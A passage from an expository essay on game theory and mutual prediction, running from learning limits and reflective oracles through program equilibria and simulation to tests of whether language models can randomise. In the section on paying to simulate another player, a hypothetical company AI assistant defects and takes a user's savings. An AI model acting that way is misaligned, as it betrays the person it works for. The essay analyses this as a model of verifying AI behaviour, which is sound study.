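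- The game is finite and zero-sum, with two players, and every equilibrium uses all the available choices. The chase is such a game.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. Each player knows his own payoffs and how chance draws the other's, but not the result of that draw.
- Both players are perfectly rational, and each discounts later payoffs at any rate he likes.
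- They base their forecasts only on what they have seen each other do.

If the added amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other, and their play doesn't come close to equilibrium. Learning to predict here means that the average squared error of the forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional mistakes.

James Jordan had found the central idea in 1993, for players who care only about the current round. Suppose that catching Holmes at Dover is worth 101 points to Moriarty instead of 100. If Moriarty thinks that Holmes will go to Dover with probability 0.4, he expects 40.4 points there and 40 at Canterbury, so he goes to Dover. Only a forecast of exactly 100/251 would leave him indifferent. After any number of chases there are only finitely many possible records, so he can have made only finitely many forecasts.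 If the payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the probability that one of those forecasts leaves him exactly indifferent is zero. Both men therefore always have a definite best choice. If both also forecast well, each would know almost for certain where the other was going, and whichever stations they had chosen, one of them would want to switch.

Players who care about the future could use more complicated plans, and Foster and Young need a longer proof for them. In the chase, its steps would be these:

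1. Suppose that both men learn to predict. There is then a long stretch in which both forecast accurately. Each can guarantee himself about the value of the game, so Moriarty can't expect much more than 40 points per chase, or Holmes much better than −40.
2. If either man were nearly certain to choose one station, the other would foresee it and could expect more than that. So both choose at random throughout the stretch.
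3. Moriarty must then be indifferent between going to Dover every time in the stretch and going to Canterbury every time. This is true only for exceptional payoffs, which have a total probability of zero.

The result limits Harsanyi's idea that private whims can replace a lottery. In a single chase, Moriarty can give the right odds for a Holmes whose whim he doesn't know. But if Holmes has the same whim in every chase, those odds describe the average of all possible Holmeses. Foster and Young stress that forecasts correct for this average are wrong for almost every individual opponent.

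### An oracle that may answer at random

The way round these results came from computer science. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to describe agents that reason perfectly about a world containing other agents like themselves, which ordinary programs can't do. They gave their programs access to an imaginary device, the reflective oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program and a number *t* between 0 and 1, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *t*. The program may toss coins, and it may also put questions to the same oracle. The oracle's answers have to meet two conditions:

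- If the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *t*, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the program outputs 1 with a probability less than *t*, the oracle always answers no.

When the probability is exactly *t*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any odds. A program's behavior can depend on the oracle's answers, which must in turn be true of that behavior, so a reflective oracle is a fixed point for all programs at once.

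The obvious threat to such a device is a liar program, which queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are false. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. When *x* is above one half, 1 − *x* is below it, and the oracle should always have answered no. When *x* is below one half, the oracle should always have answered yes. When *x* is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and the oracle may answer at random, so answering yes or no with equal probability is consistent.

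Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet the conditions for all programs at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of the fixed-point theorem. By asking about one value of *t* after another, a program can estimate another program's odds as closely as it likes, but it can never establish that they equal *t* exactly, as the diagonal argument would require.

### The chase with an oracle

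Applying the oracle to the chase requires rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Moriarty's payoffs of 100, 0 and −50 become 1, 1/3 and 0, and Holmes's payoffs of 50, 0 and −100 become 1, 2/3 and 0.

Each man then needs a query program that compares his two stations. It runs the other man's program to get a station, works out the rescaled payoffs that Dover and Canterbury would bring against it, and outputs 1 with probability

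(1 + payoff at Dover − payoff at Canterbury)/2.

The query program outputs 1 with probability above one half if Dover is better. If Holmes is at Canterbury, for example, Moriarty would get 1/3 at Dover and 1 at Canterbury, so his query program outputs 1 with probability (1 + 1/3 − 1)/2 = 1/6.

| Where the other man goes | Moriarty's query program outputs 1 with probability | Holmes's query program outputs 1 with probability |
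|---|---|---|
| Dover | 1 | 1/6 |
| Canterbury | 1/6 | 1 |

A short program chooses each man's station. It queries the oracle about whether his query program outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, and chooses Dover if the answer is yes. When Moriarty's query program runs Holmes's program, Holmes's program queries the oracle once and stops, so the simulations do not nest endlessly.

Let *q* be the probability that the oracle's answer sends Moriarty to Dover, and *p* the probability that it sends Holmes there. Moriarty's query program then outputs 1 with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/6 = (1 + 5*p*)/6, which is above one half when *p* is above 0.4. Holmes's outputs 1 with probability *q*/6 + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 5*q*/6, which is above one half when *q* is below 0.6. The oracle's two conditions therefore require:

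- *q* = 1 if *p* is above 0.4, and *q* = 0 if *p* is below 0.4
- *p* = 1 if *q* is below 0.6, and *p* = 0 if *q* is above 0.6

Definite answers lead back to the regress of mutual prediction. The only consistent answers are *q* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4, so the oracle must send Moriarty to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any finite game, programs built this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on the questions they ask. Every Nash equilibrium also has a reflective oracle that produces it.

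This changes the old objection that neither man has a reason to draw lots with exactly von Neumann's odds. Each program picks whichever station the oracle reports as better, and the oracle can answer at random when the stations are equally good. Neither man has to choose the odds, because only von Neumann's are consistent. Secrecy still matters, as it did for the ticket from the urn. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle answers each question independently, even when a question is repeated. If Moriarty asks what Holmes will do, he therefore gets an answer drawn with the right odds but independent of the one Holmes gets.

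### Beliefs about everyone who uses the oracle

These programs play once and know each other's text. Leike and colleagues extended the idea to players who have to learn. Their set of strategies contains everything that a program can compute with access to one particular reflective oracle, which includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute. They showed that a player with beliefs over this whole set stays inside it:

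1. Put all programs in a numbered list and give each some positive weight. Some programs never produce a choice, and ordinary computation can't always identify them. The oracle removes the problem by assigning the missing probability to one choice or another, so every program on the list yields a complete strategy.
2. The weighted average of all these strategies is the player's forecast. A program with the oracle can compute it, so it is in the set too.
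3. To make a best reply, the player asks the oracle which choice has the higher long-run value against this forecast. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random. A program can do this as well, so the best reply is also in the set.

Holmes's beliefs therefore give some weight to a Moriarty who reasons exactly as he does and has equally broad beliefs. Leike and colleagues note that a player with such beliefs always has a non-random best reply, but it typically lies outside the set. The best reply inside the set uses the oracle's random answers to choose between tied options.

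They then claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately. In a paper dated September 2024 and released in August 2025, Leike and Taylor, with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, found this claim incomplete. It had lacked a proof and an explicit construction of the right set of strategies, and had wrongly required each player to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supply the construction and the proof. If the players know the repeated game, and its payoffs are computable, then with probability 1 their play eventually becomes and stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. By this theorem, players who care little about later rounds end up near fifty-fifty in matching pennies, and would end up near 60/40 in the chase.

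This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the set violates purity. One strategy in the set goes through the numbered list of programs. In chase 1 it queries the oracle about the first program and makes the choice that program is less likely to make, in chase 2 it does the same with the second program, and so on. Every definite strategy in the set has a number on the list and is sure to differ from this strategy in the chase with that number, so none matches it in every chase.

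Foster and Young's theorem is compatible with the new result because it concerns payoffs drawn from a continuous range, while the construction allows only payoffs that a program can calculate. These can be put in a numbered list, so a draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting one. Learning therefore fails for almost all payoffs but succeeds for a set that includes 100, 0, −50 and any other figure that someone could specify exactly. Wyeth and colleagues explain that, for these payoffs, the oracle influences the players' forecasts enough to produce the exact ties that otherwise have probability zero.

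### Players who don't know the game

Players who don't know what game they are in may never approach equilibrium, even if they make best replies to broad beliefs that give some weight to the truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the evader always shows heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. The evader could win every round by showing the opposite of the matcher's next move. But each player started out almost certain that leaving his routine would bring him nothing from then on, so neither tries it.

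The remedy is Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933. The player picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then he updates his beliefs and picks again. Suppose Moriarty believes there is a 70 per cent chance that Holmes always goes to Dover and a 30 per cent chance that he always gets off at Canterbury. Moriarty's best reply is to go to Dover, which earns him 70 points on average. With Thompson sampling he goes to Canterbury 30 per cent of the time, which lowers his expected payoff to 47.5 but lets him try actions that a cautious player would never test.

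Leike and colleagues prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over all the environments that a program with the oracle can compute, the probability that each is making a nearly best reply approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues confirm this in their more general setting. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds, and the players don't have to know at the start that they have opponents.

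The guarantee doesn't cover situations that the players never encounter, and it compares a player's prospects only with the best still available to him. If his experiments have ruined him so completely that no choice can affect his prospects, he counts as playing optimally whatever he does. This matters in the original chase because Holmes can't try meeting Moriarty and then return to Victoria to choose again.

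### Computable in the limit

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of approximations that settles on the right answers. Their program works in stages. At stage *k* it looks for answers to the first *k* questions, to a precision of 1/2ᵏ, and checks them by running the relevant programs for *k* steps. When it finds no way to continue, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so every answer eventually settles. The strategies that rely on this oracle are also limit-computable.

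Someone could therefore stop the calculation at any time and use the latest approximation. But they couldn't tell how good it was, and there is no limit on how long a good one might take, so Holmes might not have one before his train reaches Canterbury. The chase alone doesn't require this calculation, because Fallenstein and colleagues show how to answer a finite set of questions about one another by solving an ordinary finite game. The difficulty comes from requiring beliefs that cover every possible program.

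### One oracle for two enemies

All of these results require the players to share an oracle. Without a shared oracle, players can act on different equilibria when a game has more than one, as it does when Holmes wants to meet Watson. If Holmes consults an oracle that predicts both men will go to Dover and Watson consults one that predicts both will go to Canterbury, each gets consistent answers, but they miss each other.

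For a single chase, assuming a shared oracle is harmless because there is only one equilibrium, so all reflective oracles give the same odds. But the learners' beliefs depend on the oracle's answers about infinitely many programs, and these answers can differ between oracles. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any strategy is computable with some reflective oracle, so Holmes would learn nothing from knowing only that Moriarty uses one. If Moriarty has his own oracle, his strategy may lie outside the set that Holmes considers, in which case Holmes loses his grain of truth.

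Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for human players. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, and they consider it reasonable for an agent that predicts itself. Holmes and Moriarty could also follow the same published procedure for approximating the oracle, with a fixed order of questions. In a single chase, neither would gain by departing from its answers if he expected the other to follow them. But they might get different answers if they stopped the calculation at different times. Each would also have to believe, before seeing any of the other's choices, that the other was following the procedure.

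Learning starts only after that agreement. The shared oracle already contains a consistent answer to every question about what one man will do when he predicts the other, so Holmes only has to learn which program Moriarty is running.

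## Programs that read, simulate or resemble each other (2004–2026)

A player who faces a program may not have to learn how it plays, because he may be able to read its code, run it, or recognise it as a copy of himself. Researchers in the 1980s asked whether one program could make a best reply to every other program, and the diagonal argument ruled that out. Later researchers asked only which pairs of programs are stable, meaning that neither owner would want to submit a different one.

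### Programs that look for a copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other players' programs and then chooses an action for its player. In 2004 the Israeli computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named a Nash equilibrium of such a game a "program equilibrium".

His example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player can either defect, which keeps 1 point for himself, or cooperate, which gives the other player 2 points. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2 points. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and he gets at most 1 point, so neither player can gain by switching programs.

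Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of average payoffs, provided that the players can produce them by independent random choices and that each player gets at least as much as the others could hold him to. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which gives them averages of 1.2 and 2.4 points respectively. In the chase, Holmes can hold Moriarty to 40, Moriarty can hold Holmes to −40, and the payoffs must add up to zero, so the only payoffs that qualify are 40 for Moriarty and −40 for Holmes. Reading each other's code therefore gives them no equilibrium payoffs that they didn't already have.

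The test for an exact copy is fragile, even where both players gain from it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two people who write slightly different versions of the program will defect against each other. Even an extra space makes the versions different enough to fail the test. Looser tests of the text are easy to cheat. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

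In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues proposed programs that respond to what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, two such programs do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, which makes it true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the method still works if the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

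Filan compares such a proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but in the chase one of the two men always wants to make the prophecy false. Suppose that Moriarty's program goes to Dover if it proves that Holmes will go there, and otherwise waits at Canterbury. Holmes's program gets off at Canterbury if it proves that Moriarty will go to Dover, and otherwise stays on the train. If Moriarty can search much further than Holmes, he can check that Holmes's search will fail and follow him to Dover. If Holmes can search much further, he would detect any proof that sent Moriarty to Dover and get off at Canterbury, making its conclusion false. Moriarty therefore finds no proof, waits at Canterbury and misses him. The man who can search much further wins, just as Lewis and Richardson said the man with more calculating time would.

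### Simulation with a random stop

Running an opponent's program is easier than proving things about it, especially if the program is as opaque as a large neural network. But two programs that run each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

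When two such programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each run has the same probability *e* of cooperating at once, so the probability of more than *n* runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *e* = 0.05, the average number of runs is 20, and there are more than 100 in about 0.6 per cent of cases. The innermost program cooperates, the one that ran it copies this, and the copying continues outwards to the real players.

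Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the previous round taking place inside a simulation. Because the program simulates the other player's program, differences in spacing and wording no longer matter. A player who always defects gains little, because the program cooperates with him only 5 per cent of the time. Each percentage point of cooperation he adds lowers his payoff by 0.01 directly but raises it by 0.019 through the program's response, so his best choice is to cooperate every time.

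### Two simulators in the chase

Oesterheld designed his program for players who can gain by cooperating. As an illustration of what the random stop does to enemies, suppose that each man's program goes to Dover with probability *e*. Otherwise it runs the other man's program once, with fresh random numbers, and makes the best reply to the station that comes out. Moriarty goes where the simulated Holmes went, and Holmes goes where the simulated Moriarty did not. If *q* and *p* are again the probabilities that Moriarty and Holmes go to Dover, then

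*q* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*

*p* = *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*).

The only solution is *q* = 1/(1 + (1 − *e*)²) and *p* = 1 − (1 − *e*)/(1 + (1 − *e*)²). As *e* shrinks, both approach one half.

| *e* | Moriarty's probability of Dover | Holmes's probability of Dover | Moriarty's average payoff | His average at Dover if Holmes's odds stay the same | His average if he submits a program that always goes to Dover |
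|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.552 | 0.503 | 38.8 | 50.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 37.6 | 50.0 | 1 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 0 |

This is level-k reasoning with a random level. The innermost program is a level-0 player who stays on his train, each program around it is one level higher, and the choices repeat every four levels. When *e* is small, the nest of programs is almost equally likely to end at any point in this four-level cycle. Each man is at Dover at half of those points, so he gets off there with probability close to one half.

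The result differs from von Neumann's 60/40 solution because the equations ignore the size of the payoffs. Moriarty can learn from a single run which station to prefer, but not how much is at stake, so the equations would be the same if a clean escape were worth 200 points to Holmes instead of 50. If Holmes is in effect tossing a fair coin, Moriarty would average 50 points by going to Dover every time, compared with 40 under von Neumann's solution.

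But Moriarty can't collect those 50 points by submitting a program that always goes to Dover, because Holmes's program would run it and get off at Canterbury, as the last column of the table shows. He would have to overrule his own program after Holmes had read it. If he has to keep to the program he submits, his average for very small *e* is 40 − 250(*q* − 0.6)², so his best program is von Neumann's draw with *q* = 0.6. Holmes's program then runs that draw once for itself and goes to the other station, which is Dover 40 per cent of the time. This gives Holmes the right odds without a separate lottery, provided a meeting is worth the same at both stations. That pair of programs is stable as *e* approaches zero, since Holmes can't do better than −40 against a 60/40 Moriarty. So the random stop leads to von Neumann's odds if one man simulates and the other draws lots, but not if both simulate.

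Holmes and Moriarty could try to estimate the odds of each other's choices by running several simulations instead of one. But if every program acts at once with probability *e* and otherwise runs two others, each run produces an average of 2(1 − *e*) new ones. When *e* is below one half, this average exceeds one and the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues call this "a hydra of simulations". Oesterheld's program fails for the same reason in many games with three or more players, because it has at least two opponents to run.

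Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts the numbers that come before the first one below *e*. If the list begins 0.61, 0.33, 0.02 and *e* is 0.05, the count is two, and the program behaves as if two rounds had already taken place. It reconstructs those rounds by running every program, first on the list that starts at 0.02 and then on the list that starts at 0.33. In the first run the count is zero, so the programs act immediately. The count limits the depth of the simulations, however many players there are. With this shared list, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player to. Without it, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can.

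The theorem has nothing to apply to in the chase, because Moriarty can't get more than 40 unless Holmes gets less than −40. The shared list wouldn't protect Holmes either. If he used it to choose his station, Moriarty could read the same numbers and work out where Holmes was going.

### Paying to see the other's choice

Simulating an opponent with fresh random numbers gives information only about the probabilities of the opponent's actions. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study a more powerful kind of simulation, in which one player can give up an amount *c* of payoff to learn the action the other will actually take in the real game, including the result of any random choice. They assume that the simulated player either can't tell whether he has been simulated or can't react to it.

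Their main example is a woman who could let a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including her $100,000. Without simulation, she expects the AI to defect, so she walks away. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is a second equilibrium in which she simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company makes it defect with probability 0.07. If the AI never defected, she would stop paying to check, and the company would then always make it defect. Compared with walking away, she gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000.

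In zero-sum games, Kovařík and colleagues find, only the simulator benefits. Applying their definition to the chase gives the following figures, in which the simulator bears the price himself:

| Price *c* | Moriarty can simulate: his average | Holmes's average | Holmes can simulate: his average | Moriarty's average | Moriarty's probability of Dover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | −100 | −10 | 0 | 0.9 |
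| 30 | 70 | −100 | −20 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 45 | 55 | −100 | −30 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Above 60 | 40 | −40 | −40 | 40 | 0.6 |

If Moriarty is the simulator and simulating Holmes deducts fewer than 60 points from his payoff, he always simulates and always catches Holmes. With a deduction of 59, Moriarty gains only one point over the ordinary chase, but Holmes's average loss rises from 40 to 100. Randomizing his choice doesn't help Holmes, because Moriarty sees the ticket.

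If Holmes is the simulator, he simulates Moriarty only two thirds of the time and otherwise gets off at Canterbury. Moriarty mostly goes to Dover but sometimes waits at Canterbury, which makes simulating him worth the price. As the price falls from 45 to 15, Holmes doesn't simulate him more often. Kovařík and colleagues show that this is typical. Between certain critical prices, only the simulated player's strategy changes.

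These figures depend on what the simulation contains. To predict a definite choice, Moriarty needs a copy of Holmes's program and all the inputs it will use. If he has both, simulating takes nothing off his payoff, and Holmes's program doesn't use chance, he gets 100 instead of 40. If Holmes draws his ticket from a physical source at the last moment, the copy's draw is independent of his and Moriarty gets 40 again. Oesterheld says in the interview that traders, whose programs play something close to a zero-sum game, don't want to show competitors how those programs work. A trader could safely publish a program that chooses by a 60/40 draw, but not one whose next move competitors could calculate.

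### Agents that predict themselves

A player who knows that his opponent uses the same program in the same situation can infer the opponent's decision from his own, without simulating the opponent. Oesterheld remarks that it is hard to say how similar two people are, but that copies of the same AI model are common.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of learning around this. Their starting point is the Bayesian player of Kalai and Lehrer, who has beliefs about his surroundings but treats his own choices as coming from outside them. Their agents have beliefs about whole "universes". Each universe is a hypothesis about everything that happens, including what the agent itself will do. An agent of this kind repeats three steps:

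1. It works out which action has the best prospects, given what it would believe after taking that action.
2. It takes the action and observes the result.
3. It updates its beliefs on both, so its own action counts as evidence about which universe it is in.

Suppose two such agents play each other, and each agent's beliefs give some weight to the true universe, which contains them both. By the same mathematics that Kalai and Lehrer used, each agent's predictions of both agents' actions then approach the truth. Neither agent has to add one level of "he thinks that I think" after another, because a universe with two agents who reason about each other already includes the results of that reasoning.

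The difficulty, as before, is finding a set of hypotheses that includes the agents that use it. Meulemans and colleagues offer two constructions. One extends the reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues. The other is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the predictor itself, and they prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists. This predictor is another fixed point, so the regress has again moved into a device that both agents use.

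### Cooperation with a twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program play a single round with the payoffs given above. By the usual reasoning, each should defect, because defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other does. But an agent that treats its own action as evidence of its twin's, and is certain the two will match, expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

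Meulemans and colleagues also analyse copies that don't know they are copies. The two agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that it faces a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's program was drawn independently from a large collection. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks a copy is more likely than not. Suppose that this probability starts at 0.25, and that a program from the collection has a 50% chance of defecting in the first round and a 25% chance of defecting in both of the first two rounds. Both agents defect at first. Because they are identical, they always make the same choice. Each match raises the probability of a copy, since a program from the collection would match only some of the time. The probability rises to 0.4 after one round of mutual defection and 0.57 after two, so both agents cooperate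 from the third round on.

If the initial probability that the agents are identical is too low compared with the weight of programs that defect for ever, both agents keep defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high initial probability on grounds of simplicity, because a description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

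They call the stable outcome an embedded equilibrium. A player considering a change asks what the others would be doing in the universes where he makes it, whereas in a Nash equilibrium he holds their strategies fixed. All players use the same probabilities to answer this. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if, under the shared probabilities, the others' strategies stay the same when one player changes his.

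### Likeness between enemies

Von Neumann's 60/40 solution is therefore still available to agents of this kind. But Meulemans and colleagues test their ideas on the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain by cooperating. The chase is zero-sum, so if likeness makes one man better off than von Neumann's solution does, it makes the other worse off by the same amount.

Suppose Holmes and Moriarty both believe they think so much alike that Moriarty will turn up wherever Holmes goes, and both go to Dover. Holmes gets −100, but he would expect −100 at Canterbury too, so he sees nothing to gain by getting off there, and Moriarty has no reason to change either. Each correctly foresees a definite station and makes what he regards as a best reply, a combination that Morgenstern proved impossible. His proof kept Moriarty's station fixed while Holmes considered changing his, whereas these two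 men assume that Moriarty's station would change with Holmes's.

That is much more precarious than cooperation between twins. If Holmes sees even a 1 per cent chance that Moriarty would not follow him to Canterbury, his expected payoff there is −99, so he gets off. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent keeps cooperating as long as it thinks that, if it defected, its twin would more likely than not defect too. Holmes's belief is also harder to justify, because Meulemans and colleagues rely on the principle that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations, and the situations of hunter and hunted are different. Holmes never learns that he was wrong, because he never tries Canterbury.

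Supporters of causal decision theory object to this reasoning, even for twins, because they think an agent should count only what its action brings about. Under the rival theory, evidential decision theory, on which Meulemans and colleagues base their agents, an agent should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Causal theorists reply that an agent can't affect a twin in another room, so defecting adds a point whatever the twin chooses, and cooperating only brings good news about a choice the agent doesn't control. By the same argument, if Moriarty is on his way to Dover, Holmes will save his own life by getting off at Canterbury.

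An evidential theorist can answer that exact copies with identical inputs always make the same choice, so neither twin can get the extra point by defecting while the other cooperates. But Meulemans and colleagues give the other side some support. They describe a conventional learner that also cooperates, because it believes that its own choice causes the other's. They call this belief causally incorrect, although the learner behaves just as their own agents do. Their defence is that likeness has a simple explanation, while a world that copies one's moves is an ad hoc assumption. This is a good reason to consider likeness when predicting the other player, but the dispute is over whether likeness should also count when choosing.

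The chase is also a problem for causal decision theory. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a man who knows that Death has already arranged to meet him in either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a reliable prediction of where he will be. Once he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is waiting there, so Damascus looks safer. A Holmes who follows causal decision theory and believes that Moriarty has a copy of him is in the same position. Each time he settles on a station, his decision is evidence that Moriarty will be there, so he should prefer the other one, and he repeats Morgenstern's circle in his own deliberation.

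Holmes can avoid this problem by drawing a ticket from the urn, as long as Moriarty's copy of him doesn't include the ticket. If a private draw sends Holmes to Dover, his going there is no evidence that Moriarty is there too, so the two decision theories agree on what each station is worth. With von Neumann's odds, Holmes's average loss is at most 40, whether or not Moriarty thinks exactly as he does.

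## Language models in games of mutual prediction (2025–2026)

When researchers asked language models to choose between two options with stated odds, the models almost always chose the likelier one, even though they seem well suited to drawing a ticket from von Neumann's urn. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and picking one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

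Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 49 per cent, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and just above one half they switched to "1". Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum, which gives unlikely words a greater chance of being chosen, made almost no difference. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with a single correct answer causes this, but their experiments don't test that explanation.

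In the chase, a Holmes who behaved like this and was told to go to Dover with probability 0.4 would get off at Canterbury almost every time. A Moriarty told to go to Dover with probability 0.6 would almost always go there. This produces Doyle's ending and repeats the mistake in von Neumann and Morgenstern's footnote, which replaced a probability of 60 per cent with certainty. A Moriarty who knew Holmes's habit would wait at Canterbury and get an average payoff of nearly 100 instead of 40.

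Yang and Zhang also gave five models a form of matching pennies in which the matcher should choose heads 40 per cent of the time. The models could work out the correct probabilities but didn't follow them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again jumped from one option to the other as the correct probability passed one half, while the other three followed irregular patterns that were also wrong.

### Choosing the odds and carrying them out

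A model can fail to play von Neumann's solution because it picks the wrong odds or because it can't follow the right ones. Foster tested the two causes separately. To test the choice of odds, he used Goeree and Holt's game, in which a matcher chooses Top or Bottom and an evader chooses Left or Right. The matcher gets *k* times a base amount for Top and Left, with *k* equal to 2, 4 or 8. Every other prize is either the base amount or twice that amount. In equilibrium the matcher chooses Top half the time whatever *k* is, and the evader chooses Left with probability 1/*k*.

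Foster tested three models whose weights anyone can download and three commercial ones, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The commercial models are their companies' smaller ones, though Foster calls them "frontier" models, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. The prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed both players' payoffs. It didn't mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomise, and nobody received any money. Each decision began a new conversation, and Foster varied the options' order and the letters that labelled them.

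When *k* was 8, models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, much as Goeree and Holt's human matchers had. The table gives the figures with and without a tool that supplied random numbers. The last two columns show how much an opponent could earn above the equilibrium payoff by learning the model's pattern of choices, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

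| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Left, no tool | Left, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
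| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

Ignorance of the theory doesn't explain these choices. Foster read 68 replies in full, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. All 48 tried to calculate the equilibrium odds, and nearly all got them right, but each then chose one option. Some of the evaders picked the option with the higher equilibrium probability. Others reasoned that both options would pay them the same and picked the one with the higher joint earnings. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

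This is the old objection to drawing lots. No single reply of this kind is a mistake against an opponent who plays the equilibrium odds, but the same prompt produces the same choice. For 65 of the 72 versions of the matcher's prompt at the two higher values of *k*, Gemma chose Top in all 40 replies. Harsanyi's players didn't need a lottery because each had a whim that the other couldn't observe, but anyone with access to Gemma can find out its choice by running the same prompt.

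Averages can hide this predictability. When *k* was 2 and the matcher's two options were equally attractive, Gemma chose whichever was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first equally often, so Gemma chose Top exactly 50 per cent of the time, the equilibrium rate, even though an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

The resemblance to human players should also be treated with some caution, because the experiment was evidently in Gemini's training data. In the versions with a base prize of $100, Gemini's reasoning mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42 per cent of its replies as matcher when *k* was 4.

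### Random numbers and past choices

Foster tested whether models could follow odds they were given by removing the opponent and the prizes and stating the probability of each option. Without the tool, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the likelier option when the probabilities were unequal, and the other two models nearly always did. With the tool, which returned a number between 0 and 1, the average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. That is close to the error expected from chance alone if the models followed the odds exactly.

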